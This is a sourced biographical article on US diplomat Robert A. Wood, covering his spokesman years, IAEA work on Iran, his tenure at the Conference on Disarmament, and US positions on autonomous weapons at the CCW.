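# Robert A. Wood: US diplomat, disarmament ambassador and UN envoy

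## Who is Robert Wood, and how did he become an ambassador?

Robert A. Wood is a retired American diplomat who spent more than three decades in government, much of it speaking publicly for the United States. He was a State Department spokesman from 2008 to 2010. From 2014 to 2021 he was US ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament (CD), the Geneva body for negotiating arms control treaties, which acts only by consensus. His last post was at the United Nations in New York, from 2022 to 2025, according to Fox News' short profile *Robert Wood*. His formal title there was Alternate Representative for Special Political Affairs, an ambassador who handles Security Council business, though the press often called him "deputy ambassador".

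Wood was a Foreign Service officer, a career diplomat who serves presidents of either party. He joined in 1988, under Ronald Reagan, and worked for seven presidents. Foreign Service officers must state the government's position at press briefings and conferences, even if they disagree with it. They can object inside the department, including through the Dissent Channel, a protected route for memos to the leadership that dates from 1971, or they can resign. Wood's statements in office are therefore good evidence of US policy on the day he made them, but not of his private opinion.

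### Public affairs posts, 1988 to 2008

Wood earned a bachelor's degree at the City University of New York and entered the Foreign Service through the US Information Agency (USIA), according to *Robert A. Wood* (McLellan, 2016), a biographical entry by a researcher on Black American ambassadors. USIA was the government's public diplomacy arm from 1953 to 1999. It ran libraries and exchange programmes abroad, oversaw the Voice of America radio service, and staffed the press and cultural sections of embassies. Its officers dealt with the public abroad, while their State Department colleagues dealt with foreign governments. The State Department then absorbed most of the agency, including its officers, in 1999.

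The department's official biography, *Ambassador Robert Wood*, lists public affairs jobs in Mexico City, Lagos, Islamabad and Pretoria but gives no dates. In Washington he advised the Bureau of African Affairs on public affairs, assisted the under secretary for public diplomacy, and held positions dealing with the Balkans. He speaks German, Spanish and French.

The firm dates in Wood's career begin in 2001, when he became deputy spokesman at the US Mission to the United Nations in New York, a post he held until 2004. In *Statement of Ambassador Robert A. Wood* (2022), he told senators that he had seen the UN at its best there just after the attacks of 11 September. He cited Security Council Resolution 1373, which set up the Council's counter-terrorism committee, and Resolution 1267, which imposed sanctions on the Taliban and al-Qaida. The Council adopted Resolution 1373 that September, but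 it had adopted Resolution 1267 in October 1999, before his posting began. From 2004 to 2008 he served in Berlin as press attaché, the embassy officer who deals with the host country's journalists.

### At the State Department podium, 2008 to 2010

In July 2008 Wood returned to Washington as Deputy Spokesman and Deputy Assistant Secretary for Public Affairs. He briefed reporters and helped run the bureau that handles the department's relations with the press and public. He started under George W. Bush and Condoleezza Rice and stayed on under Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton.

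Wood was temporarily promoted during the change of government, becoming Acting Assistant Secretary and Acting Department Spokesman after Assistant Secretary Sean McCormack left on 16 January 2009, according to the U.S. State Department's *Sean McCormack*. He was only acting as Assistant Secretary because the Senate had not confirmed him. The post required confirmation until a law of August 2012 removed the requirement, according to the U.S. State Department's *Assistant Secretaries of State for Public Affairs*. Wood's official biography says the acting period lasted for the first six months of the Obama administration. That seems rounded up, at least for the assistant secretaryship, because Crowley (2009), the permanent replacement, wrote on 1 June 2009 that he had started the job "last week", a little over four months after the inauguration. By November, Wood (2009) was speaking under his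 old title again in *Remarks by Deputy Department Spokesperson Robert Woods on the P5+1 Meeting*.

He also travelled with Clinton and wrote posts for the department's blog on her trips, including those to Mexico, the Middle East and Kenya. When he handed a press roundtable in Seoul over to her in February 2009, she joked, "Well, what is there left to say?" (Clinton, 2009, *Working Toward Change in Perceptions of U.S. Engagement Around the World*).

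A State Department spokesman answers mostly from guidance prepared that morning. The press office works out what reporters are likely to ask, the bureaus responsible for each country draft answers, and other offices with a stake in the matter clear the wording. Where there is no guidance, it is safest to repeat what a superior has already said in public. Eight days into the Obama administration, a reporter asked for a reaction to a demand by Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, that Obama apologise for past American crimes. In *Daily Press Briefing on Iran by State Department Spokesperson Robert Wood* (2009), Wood replied that he had not seen the comments, and referred the reporter to Obama's earlier remarks and to what Clinton had said the day before. The new administration was still reviewing its Iran policy, so he had no other authority to cite.

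Wood used the same method at greater length on 21 April 2009. In *Daily Press Briefing* (2009), he opened with prepared points on Sri Lanka, where the army was closing in on the last territory of the Tamil Tigers (LTTE) and civilians were trapped between them. His points balanced one side against the other. He said that tens of thousands of civilians had escaped but many more remained, that both sides were firing into the no-fire zone and should stop, and that the government should let in the UN and the Red Cross.

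Reporters then asked about matters the points had not covered, including whether anyone above the US ambassador in Colombo had pressed the Sri Lankan government. Wood said that Clinton had raised the war in various meetings, though he could not remember exactly with whom. When a reporter said the effort was not working, Wood conceded that "the government and the LTTE have not been heeding our calls." The same reporter asked whether a military victory might lead to another war. Wood declined to predict, saying, "I can't make that kind of judgment."

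Wood gave reporters consistent answers about Russia. He referred a question about a cancelled NATO-Russia meeting to NATO. He said NATO exercises in Georgia, which had fought a war with Russia the previous August, were routine, long planned and no threat to anyone. He gave much the same answer when one reporter asked if he regretted the exercises and another asked whether holding them so near the border was wise. He ended the second reply by saying, "I don't know what more to say about it."

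Wood had more trouble with questions about Libya. Clinton had met Mutassim Qadhafi, the Libyan national security adviser and a son of the country's ruler, that same day. Wood called the meeting productive and said it had covered security cooperation and the broader relationship. He would not say whether they had discussed Fathi El-Jahmi, a jailed Libyan dissident, or whether human rights had come up at all. When the reporter pointed out that he had volunteered one topic, security, while refusing to confirm another, Wood replied only in general terms that human rights mattered and that the United States had raised them with Libya "on numerous occasions". That was presumably safe to say because it described past policy, and it did not reveal what Clinton had said that morning.

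On 20 April a reporter asked Wood about arrests of Turkish intellectuals, writers and professors, and he promised to look into it. Asked again on the 21st, he said he had nothing more to say, then added that Washington had seen the reports and was confident Turkey would handle the cases in line with its own laws and constitution. This answer did not commit the United States to anything. The transcript does not include Wood's own opinion of the arrests or of the Libyan government.

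### The Durban statements

The department also issued written statements under Wood's name. The best known concerned the Durban Review Conference, a UN meeting on racism due to open in Geneva on 20 April 2009. It followed up a 2001 conference in Durban, South Africa, from which the United States had withdrawn because it thought the conference focused disproportionately on Israel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2009 U.N. Durban Review Conference*. The new administration had to decide whether to attend the 2009 meeting, and the department issued three statements in seven weeks.

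The first, of 27 February, which the news agency JTA (2009) reprinted in full, called the draft conference document "not salvageable" and set conditions for coming back. An acceptable text had to

- be shorter;
- not reaffirm the 2001 Durban declaration "in toto", that is, as a whole;
- not single out any one country or conflict;
- not embrace the idea of "defamation of religion", which Washington saw as a threat to free speech;
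- go no further than the 2001 declaration on reparations for slavery.

By 13 April the negotiators had met most of these. In *Durban Review Conference* (2009), Wood welcomed a shorter draft without the language on a single country, defamation or reparations. He still objected that the draft reaffirmed the 2001 declaration and that a passage on "incitement" to religious hatred could restrict free expression. The statement praises the negotiators for shortening the text, but oddly it also repeats word for word the February sentence that any viable text "must be shortened". That repetition is more likely to come from a department reusing approved language than from a person speaking his own mind.

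The United States announced its refusal on 18 April in a statement that JTA (2009) also published in full. It affirmed its commitment to ending racism, thanked other delegations, including Russia as chair, and called the document "significantly improved". But it argued that reaffirming the 2001 declaration would have the same effect as adopting it again. It believed that declaration had singled out one conflict and prejudged questions that only Israelis and Palestinians could settle by negotiation. It also raised the objection about incitement and concluded that "with regret, the United States will not join the review conference."

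Stabroek News' *US will boycott UN conference on racism* (2009) attributed the announcement to Wood and reported that it ended weeks of deliberation inside the administration, which had come under strong Israeli pressure to stay away. The American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby, thanked Obama, Clinton and Susan Rice, the ambassador to the UN, but not Wood, who had only announced the decision.

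### Vienna, 2010 to 2013

Wood then moved from press work to helping run a diplomatic mission. His official biography lists him as Deputy US Permanent Representative to the International Organizations in Vienna from 2010 to July 2013. McLellan calls him "deputy chief of mission", the usual term for an embassy's second-in-command, but the State Department's title is better. The largest of the organisations was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN agency that inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons.

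When an ambassador is away or the post is empty, the deputy takes charge with the title of chargé d'affaires. Wood held that title by May 2012, when he gave the *Statement by Chargé d'Affaires Robert A. Wood to the 2015 Review Conference* (Wood, 2012) at a meeting on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some outlets called him an ambassador that year, although the Senate did not confirm him as one until 2014. Recknagel (2012), in *U.S. IAEA Envoy Says Iran 'Not Fooling Anyone'*, called him the acting US ambassador to the IAEA, and The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sets March Deadline for Iran's Cooperation* (2012) called him "Ambassador".

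His main subject was Iran. In his June 2012 *Statement by Chargé d'Affaires Wood on Iran*, Wood told the IAEA's Board of Governors that Iran was expanding uranium enrichment, which the Security Council had ordered it to suspend, and was still not answering questions about possible past weapons work. Iran had produced more than 6,000 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to up to 5 percent, and nearly 150 kilograms enriched to up to 20 percent. It had over 1,000 centrifuges at Fordow, a plant it had built in secret. At Parchin, a military site, the agency had seen almost no activity for years at the spot it wanted to visit. Extensive work began there after the agency asked for access, and Wood asked why Iran would deny access if it had nothing to hide.

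Much of the factual material came from the IAEA director general's report. The United States concluded from it that Iran's low-enriched uranium would be enough for several weapons if enriched further, that Iran had no immediate peaceful need for it, and that Fordow's size did not suit any plausible civil purpose. It also concluded that the plant should shut at once.

At the same session, Wood (2012), in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Resolution in the Syrian Arab Republic*, discussed a reactor that Syria had secretly built at Dair Alzour. The Board had found Syria in breach of its obligations a year earlier. Syria now said fighting in the country prevented it from cooperating. Wood called this "a cynical rationale" because the Syrian government was itself using lethal force against civilians.

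In September, after the Board passed another resolution on Iran, Wood (2012), in *Statement by Robert Wood, Chargé d'Affaires, U.S. Mission to the IAEA*, said, "My hope is that they will come around". Although he said "my", he was speaking as head of the mission, and pressure on Iran in pursuit of a diplomatic settlement was American policy. In November he gave Iran a deadline of March 2013, almost certainly set in Washington, to begin substantive cooperation. If Iran missed it, The Iran Primer's excerpts show, the United States would urge the Board to consider reporting the lack of progress to the Security Council.

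### Brussels and the Senate, 2013 to 2014

In August 2013 Wood became deputy chief of mission at the US Mission to the European Union in Brussels. McLellan adds that he ran the mission as chargé after Ambassador William Kennard left, which his official biography doesn't mention. State Department records support this. Kennard's term ended on 29 July 2013, according to the U.S. State Department's *William E. Kennard*. The U.S. State Department's *Key Officers List* (2013) for 16 September and its *Key Officers List* (2013) for 29 October both show Wood as chargé in Brussels, with another officer acting as his deputy. Both also still show a Robert Wood as deputy in Vienna, probably an outdated entry. The next ambassador was appointed on 13 February 2014, according to the U.S. State Department's *Anthony Luzzatto Gardner*, so Wood may have led the mission for six months or more.

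Kennard and Gardner were "non-career" appointees, whom a president picks from outside the Foreign Service. Wood became an ambassador from within it, but the legal steps are the same for career and non-career appointees. The president nominates a candidate, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee normally holds a hearing and votes on whether to send the nomination to the full Senate. If the Senate consents, the president makes the appointment. Long service does not entitle an officer to any of these steps, and a nomination can remain pending for months.

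Obama nominated Wood in 2013 to represent the United States at the Conference on Disarmament. At his hearing on 4 February 2014, Wood set out the administration's arms control priorities and promised to consult the committee if confirmed (*Statement of Robert A. Wood*, 2014). The Senate approved him by voice vote, which does not record individual votes, nearly seven months after his first nomination (ExchangeMonitor, *Senate Confirms Ambassador to Conference on Disarmament*, 2014). Sources disagree on the date of the vote. The State Department's official biography gives 15 July 2014, ExchangeMonitor's report gives 14 July, and McLellan gives 21 July. The State Department's date is the one to use unless the Senate's own record contradicts it. Wood arrived in Geneva on 13 August, according to a notice on the US mission's page *The United States Supports the Full Inclusion of Women in Disarmament*.

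## What did he do as US disarmament ambassador in Geneva?

Wood represented the United States at the Conference on Disarmament (CD) from August 2014 until October 2021, under Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden. The CD negotiated no treaty in those seven years, so most of his public work was stating American positions and arguing with other governments. His portfolio also included biological weapons, the New START nuclear treaty with Russia, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum where states discuss autonomous weapons.

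### How the CD works, and why it deadlocks

The CD has 65 member states and meets for 24 weeks a year. According to NTI's *Conference on Disarmament*, the UN houses, staffs and funds it, but the members adopt their own rules and agenda. The CD and its predecessors negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans biological and toxin weapons. The last treaty they negotiated was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. India refused to accept the final text, so supporters had to take it to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a text by majority vote.

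Under the consensus rule, any member can block a decision, whether on procedure or on a treaty text. Before members can negotiate anything, they must agree on a programme of work, which sets out the year's subjects and what the CD may do on each. A state that dislikes one possible treaty can therefore stop the talks from starting. In May 2009 members adopted a programme that included talks on fissile material, but Pakistan blocked the arrangements for carrying it out, and the programme lapsed at the end of the session.

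Members disagree about whether the consensus rule is to blame. In October 2016 Iran told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that the machinery was "totally innocent" and that certain nuclear-armed states lacked political will. Turkey also said the Conference on Disarmament's procedures were not the problem, while Spain objected to treating consensus as an individual veto (United Nations, *First Committee, 22nd meeting*, 2016). Iran and Turkey had a point, since members negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention under the same rule, but it does allow one state to hold up the other 64.

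The presidency rotates among members in alphabetical order, and each president serves for four weeks, as UNODA's *Conference on Disarmament* explains. Members do not elect the president, so they cannot vote down one they object to. Pakistan took its turn in August 2026, according to APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026).

### Nomination and confirmation

Obama announced on 12 December 2013 that he intended to nominate Wood (The White House, *President Obama Announces More Key Administration Posts*, 2013), and sent the nomination to the Senate the next day (Obama, *Presidential Nominations Sent to the Senate*, 2013). The Senate ended its session without acting on it and returned it on 3 January, along with dozens of others (Congressional Record, 2014). Obama resubmitted it three days later (The White House, *Presidential Nominations Sent to the Senate*, 2014).

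ExchangeMonitor's trade report *State Dept. Official Robert Wood Nominated as Top U.S. Rep to CD* (2014) is dated 17 March 2014 and places the nomination on the previous Friday. That date cannot be right, because Wood had already testified as the nominee on 4 February. A nomination on Friday 13 December 2013 would fit, so the article probably dates from that month and was misdated on the website.

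The Senate confirmed Wood on 15 July 2014 without using the available debate time, according to the Congressional Record's *Nomination of James D. Nealon to Be Ambassador Extraordinary and Plenipotentiary* (2014).

### What he set out to do

In his testimony, Wood named one US priority for the CD, a Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty (FMCT). Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon needs. The treaty would ban further production of it for weapons but would not by itself dismantle any warheads. Wood argued that an FMCT would end production in the states still producing the material, cap stockpiles worldwide and provide a basis for later cuts.

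He told senators that Pakistan had resisted the start of negotiations. Pakistan objects that a ban on new production alone would leave existing stocks of fissile material untouched, and India's stock is larger than Pakistan's if its civilian plutonium counts. Other states also wanted the treaty to cover existing stocks, but were willing to argue for this during the negotiations. Reaching Critical Will's *UN General Assembly plenary on revitalizing multilateral disarmament negotiations indicates continued deadlock* pointed out that they could always walk out or refuse to ratify the result. In 2016 members considered a programme of work that would have allowed a treaty to cover past production. Spain called it "progressive and generous", but it did not win consensus either.

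Wood's broader aim was "step-by-step" nuclear disarmament, in which each agreement builds on the last and includes strong verification. He was to handle the disarmament article (Article VI) of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also promised to do all he could to make the Conference on Disarmament an active contributor to peace and security.

By October 2021, negotiations on a fissile material cutoff treaty had not begun. Step-by-step disarmament had made only slightly more progress. The United States and Russia met New START's limits in 2018 and extended the treaty in 2021, preserving its verification rules, but they agreed to no further cuts, and their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2019. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document at their 2015 review conference.

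The CD set up subsidiary bodies for discussion in 2018. When Wood became CD president in March 2019, he opened by regretting that members had failed to agree on a British proposal for new ones, according to UN Geneva (2019). An ambassador could do little about this, because Pakistan's objection rested on its rivalry with India and further nuclear cuts depended on decisions in Washington and Moscow.

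### Biological weapons and New START

Wood was also US Special Representative for Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) issues and US Commissioner on the Bilateral Consultative Commission, according to *Ambassador Robert Wood*. The BWC has no inspectorate, and its meetings and small support staff depend on members' contributions. Sanders-Zakre (2017) reported in *U.S. Signals Shift at UN First Committee* that the US delegation to the committee spoke in favour of funding the convention in 2017. Wood spoke for the delegation on other subjects that session, but she does not attribute this statement to him.

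The BCC was the US-Russian body that handled the implementation of New START, which limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026. It met in private, so outsiders know little about what Wood did there. In October 2021, he publicly told reporters that Avangard, a Russian hypersonic glide vehicle launched on a ballistic missile, was in essence "captured in the New START agreement" (Nebehay, 2021, *U.S. concerned by possible Chinese, Russian uses of hypersonic weapons*). This meant that the treaty's limits already applied to at least one of the new weapons worrying Washington.

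### The nuclear weapons ban treaty

By the time Wood arrived, many states without nuclear weapons had lost patience with step-by-step disarmament. They began to argue for a ban on humanitarian grounds, stressing what nuclear weapons would do to people. In October 2014, Wood told the First Committee that the United States understood their "sincere motivations" but would not endorse a new disarmament proposal outside its existing plans, according to *U.S. Official* (Jacobson and Bradley, 2014).

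Two years later the committee debated whether to start negotiating a nuclear ban. *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks* (Reif, 2016) reprinted part of Wood's speech of 14 October. Wood said a ban would not improve security, lead to real reductions or allow verification. In his view the obstacle to disarmament was the political and security situation, and a lack of legal instruments had little to do with it. He said the United States was ready to make further cuts with Russia and to negotiate an FMCT, but other states were unwilling or were building up their arsenals.

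Austria's ambassador, Thomas Hajnoczi, responded to the case for deterrence the same day. He said that if nuclear weapons were indispensable to national security, more states would want them. He accepted that a ban would not eliminate them overnight, but said it would provide a legal basis on which states could later build a system for verified elimination. He added that no comparable treaty had started with every country taking part.

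Wood was right that a ban could not remove weapons from states that refused to join it. His case for the step-by-step alternative was weaker, because that approach had produced no new US-Russian reduction treaty since 2010 and no FMCT talks. Indonesia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement of mostly developing countries, told the committee that month that the approach had failed, according to the United Nations' *States Must Be Flexible, Creative in Finding Common Ground*.

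Despite heavy US lobbying, the committee voted 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to begin negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. A commentator in the Future of Life Institute's *Historic UN vote banning nuclear weapons* called American opposition "a profound mistake" but described Wood as "a good man". States adopted the treaty in July 2017, and it took effect in January 2021 with no nuclear-armed states as members.

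US opposition continued under Trump. In a November 2017 email quoted by Sanders-Zakre, Wood wrote that the treaty "will not result in the elimination of a single nuclear warhead". In an email nine days earlier, Hajnoczi had blamed the division in the committee on the nuclear powers, which he said were failing to meet their NPT obligations. He also suspected a legal motive for the opposition. If enough states treat a rule as binding, it can become customary international law and may bind countries that never signed the treaty, but a state that objects persistently from the start can claim an exemption.

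Other US positions did change. The United States had supported resolutions on the test-ban treaty and the Arms Trade Treaty in 2016, but abstained on both in 2017. Wood said the new administration was reviewing international agreements. The United States also co-sponsored a Japanese resolution that made disarmament depend more heavily on easing international tension and weakened the previous year's call for FMCT talks. New Zealand's ambassador, Dell Higgie, said she was disappointed with it. The US delegation still voted for a separate resolution calling for an FMCT, so Wood's main aim from 2014 remained US policy.

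### Syria and Venezuela in the chair

Syria began its turn as president of the Conference on Disarmament on 29 May 2018, during a civil war in which the United States and others accused its government of using chemical weapons. Wood called Syria's presidency a travesty and walked out, according to VOA. He then returned and said Syria had "neither the credibility nor the moral authority" to lead the body that negotiated the chemical weapons treaty, The Media Line reported. Syria's ambassador, Hussam Edin Aala, promised to do the job with transparency and professionalism and told other countries not to "poison the atmosphere".

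The walkout could not end Syria's presidency of the conference. Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, said Washington would have tried to block it if the rules had allowed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US walks out of disarmament conference to protest Syrian presidency*. Wood stayed away altogether on 5 June, saying that Syria was using the presidency to "normalize" its government (Arab News, *US boycotts world disarmament body over Syria presidency*, 2018). The Obama administration had likewise kept its ambassador out of meetings that Iran chaired in 2013.

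A year later Venezuela took the chair directly after the United States, in alphabetical order. Washington no longer recognised Nicolás Maduro as president and backed the opposition leader, Juan Guaidó. Nebehay (2019) reported in *US walks out of UN arms forum as Venezuela takes chair* that Wood walked out on 28 May 2019 and said a Guaidó representative "should be sitting in that chair right now". He described the Maduro government as "in essence dead", although it still controlled the country's institutions.

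Venezuela's ambassador, Jorge Valero, called the walkout "ridiculous" and said that Wood had left alone and that "today David beat Goliath", according to Associated Press' *Venezuelan envoy lashes back after US walkout from UN body*. Wood said that a dozen mostly Latin American countries had also decided not to take part. Both claims could be true, since those countries may not have come to the meeting. Pakistan said there that it regretted the absence of some members.

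Other delegations complained at the session about politics in the CD. Russia said the American action would deepen divisions and cause the 2019 session to fail. Syria accused the United States of using its own presidency to promote a national agenda and attack other states. But Indonesia, Mexico and Zimbabwe credited the US presidency for its work, according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Holds First Plenary Under the Presidency of Venezuela* (2019). The boycott probably did little harm to the CD, which Wood conceded "isn't doing very much right now".

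### Russia and the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating it in 2014, which Russia denied. The Trump administration said it would begin a six-month withdrawal on 2 February 2019 unless Russia gave up the missile in question, the 9M729.

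On 21 January Wood told the CD that Russia had "only one path forward": to verifiably destroy all the missiles, their launchers and associated equipment. He added that the United States would not "stand idly by" while others cheated, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Envoy Blasts Russia's 'Irresponsible' Behavior*. Russia's deputy disarmament ambassador, Aleksandr Deineko, rejected the ultimatum and said the treaty did not prohibit the missile.

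Reuters' *Russia Rejects U.S. Call to Destroy Missile in Arms Pact Row* (2019) reported that Moscow offered to put the missile on display. Two days after Wood's speech, the Russian defence ministry showed foreign observers a launcher and a missile container, but SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, found it unclear whether either held a 9M729. Even if one did, a static display would have been poor evidence of the missile's range. The United States left the treaty that August. The previous administration had made the same accusation against Russia, but Trump chose to respond by withdrawing.

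### China's nuclear build-up and hypersonic weapons

China became a more prominent subject in Wood's last months, under Biden. In July 2021, after reports that China was building 119 missile silos in its western desert, he expressed "great concern" and urged Beijing to talk directly with other nuclear powers, according to Larson (2021). The Trump administration had also wanted China in nuclear talks, but Beijing usually answered that the United States and Russia had far larger arsenals and should cut them first.

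In October the *Financial Times* reported that China had tested a nuclear-capable hypersonic glide weapon that circled the globe and missed its target. Such weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, which makes them hard to track and intercept. Wood told reporters that none of the United States, China or Russia knew how to defend against the technology. He said Washington had held back from military uses of it and now had to "respond in kind", though he hoped states could eventually agree on principles or legal limits. China's foreign ministry denied the report and said it had carried out a routine test of a space vehicle in July.

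Wood's account made the American programme sound more reluctant and less advanced than it was. The United States had already tested hypersonic weapons, including one that failed in April, according to AFP's *US 'very concerned' over China's hypersonic test* (2021). He also described Russia's Avangard as "not quite developed yet", but AFP reported that it had been in service since late 2019. He acknowledged, however, that efforts to counter such weapons would speed up the arms race. He left Geneva the following week.

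## What did he say about autonomous weapons and AI?

Wood said little in public about autonomous weapons, and what he did say was US policy. He discussed them briefly in at least two speeches on conventional arms to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, in October 2014 and October 2018. Most of the detailed American statements came from Michael Meier, a State Department lawyer, and from delegates whom the published texts do not name.

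### The CCW, LAWS and the GGE

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that its members consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its detailed rules are in five protocols, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Members can regulate a new kind of weapon by adding another protocol. The 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before they came into wide use, so supporters of an early ban on autonomous weapons cite it as a precedent.

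The CCW meets in Geneva and decides by consensus, like the CD, but it is a treaty that any state can join. According to Human Rights Watch (2016), 123 states had joined by December 2016. Members meet every year, hold a larger review conference about every five years, and decide what their experts will discuss next. They work within international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how armies fight. They have therefore been able to discuss autonomous weapons year after year, although any one of them can block a treaty on the subject.

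Diplomats use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), usually for weapons that could select and attack targets without further human action, but states have not agreed on a definition. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, uses "killer robots" for weapons that do this without "meaningful human control", according to its press release in the Future of Life Institute's *Handful of Countries* (2018). Meier (2015), in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, said the talks concerned future weapons, not remotely piloted aircraft or other existing systems. That exclusion mattered because some ships already had defences that could fire at incoming missiles without an operator choosing each target.

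CCW members held informal expert meetings on LAWS in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. At the review conference in December 2016, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to meet for ten days in 2017, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The GGE can make recommendations, but only CCW members can act on them, at their annual meetings and review conferences.

### The statement of October 2014

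On 22 October 2014, ten weeks after he arrived in Geneva, Wood spoke in the First Committee's debate on conventional weapons. His speech, Wood (2014), *69th UNGA First Committee Discussion on Conventional Weapons*, also covered the Arms Trade Treaty, landmines, small arms and shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles.

He began the passage on lethal autonomous weapons systems by defending the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as the forum for discussing them. He said the United States had joined the convention and all five of its protocols, and valued it for bringing together states with different security concerns. Russia, China, India and Israel are also members, so any agreement there would include the countries most likely to build such weapons and, under the consensus rule, would need their approval.

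Wood welcomed the turnout at the May meeting, where he said states had begun educating themselves and each other. The United States wanted the discussions to continue in the CCW and was working with other members on a mandate for 2015, but he said it was "still too early to determine where these discussions might or should lead". He did not predict an outcome or say which one Washington wanted, so he neither endorsed a treaty nor ruled one out.

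Wood proposed further expert talks on the policy, technical, legal and operational challenges of autonomy, and on "the comprehensive review of weapon systems". In a weapons review, a government checks a new weapon before its forces use it. Lawyers assess whether the weapon is legal, and in the broader American version engineers and commanders also test whether it works as intended. Wood said such talks could support a framework in which states might address concerns about weapons with "varying degrees of autonomy". Each state would judge its own weapons under such a framework, instead of being held to a common limit by a ban.

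Wood did not mention ethics, but three weeks later Meier listed the "legal, technical, military, and ethical" issues in *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014). The difference may be only in the drafting.

In the same speech, Wood said the United States would not use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula and would destroy stocks it did not need for South Korea's defence. The Obama administration was therefore willing to accept specific limits on a weapon already known to harm civilians, but on LAWS it committed only to more discussion.

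The agreed American position was that it was too early to decide where the talks should lead. Meier told CCW members on 13 November that such a decision was "premature", and he used the same word in April 2015. He also put forward a more concrete plan than Wood had. The United States wanted at least five days of discussion in 2015, and it hoped that work on weapons reviews would produce best practices, possibly in time for the 2016 review conference.

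### Later statements, 2015 and 2018

In October 2015 the US delegation told the First Committee that it looked forward to a "robust" programme of CCW work for 2016, without saying what the result should be. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Concern & support at First Committee* (2015) reprinted this part of the statement. Wood may not have delivered the statement. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from First Committee 2015* (2015) lists him as the speaker for several other American statements that month but lists no speaker for this one. At least 32 states raised autonomous weapons at that session, up from 23 the year before. Pakistan called for a pre-emptive ban and an immediate moratorium on production and use.

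The United Nations' *First Committee 18th meeting* (2018) covers two interventions by Wood on 25 October 2018. During a long procedural dispute at the start, he tried to stop the committee from considering a Russian draft resolution on the INF Treaty because Russia had submitted it after the deadline. In his later speech on conventional weapons, he said the United States supported the outcome of that year's GGE. He called the group "successful and productive despite some States' efforts to politicize the discussions", but did not name those states.

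He justified this verdict by saying that delegates had discussed complex topics, heard from military experts, and adopted a report with ten possible guiding principles for future work. He wanted more of what he called "reality-based discussions". This was a firmer position than in 2014, since he was now defending a particular result, a set of non-binding principles. Many other governments wanted the GGE to start negotiating a treaty.

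### The American position

In April 2015, Meier explained that the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, neither encouraged nor prohibited the development of LAWS. It set technical criteria, required senior officials to approve such weapons, and added requirements to the normal acquisition process. These were meant to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks, and to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

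The word "judgment" restricts a military less than "control" does. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to send a weapon, even if nobody supervises it when it fires. "Appropriate" also lets the required level vary with the weapon and the situation. In 2019 the delegation said the key issue was ensuring that machines help carry out commanders' intentions, according to a summary on the page of the U.S. Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament.

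By September 2020 the Americans had set out their ideas on weapons reviews in some detail. A delegate whom the transcript does not name recommended several practices to the GGE, in the United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020):

- developers should consult legal advisers regularly, so that problems come to light early;
- lawyers should review a weapon again if its makers modify it or its users plan to employ it in a significantly different way;
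- the review should recommend ways to reduce the likelihood of harm to civilians;
- reviewers should understand the weapon's likely effects in different settings, on the basis of realistic tests.

The delegate also proposed rigorous testing and training, a clear chain of command and a system of military discipline, so that people would remain accountable for what a weapon did. States would share good practices where security and commercial secrecy allowed.

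The same delegate argued that one of the main challenges was how to use the technology for humanitarian and security benefits. In its opening statement on 21 September, the delegation gave the example of reducing the risks to civilians in military operations. The United States relied on one of the GGE's guiding principles, that such technology could help armies comply with IHL. CCW members had endorsed the principle in 2019.

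### The case for a treaty, and the American replies

Critics wanted a treaty that would require meaningful human control over the use of force. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told a CCW meeting in March 2019 that many of the 90 states present wanted to negotiate one. She added, in *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, that more than 4,500 AI experts had called for a treaty in open letters since 2015. The United States did not accept "meaningful human control" as the standard and continued to use its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

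The two sides also disagreed about whether the law of war was enough to govern autonomous weapons. That law requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions. In 2015, Mexico argued that autonomous weapons could not in principle guarantee any of this, and that states should regulate them before anyone used them indiscriminately. In 2020, the American delegate replied that existing law was "a robust and coherent framework" and that the United States had "not been persuaded" that a new treaty was necessary. The delegate added that technology was changing fast and that a treaty's conclusions might soon become obsolete.

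The warning about obsolete rules has some merit as an objection to a treaty that regulates particular technologies. It is a much weaker objection to a general duty to keep people in control, because that duty would not depend on how a weapon worked. If nobody can predict what the weapons will do, it is also hard to be confident that present law will cover them.

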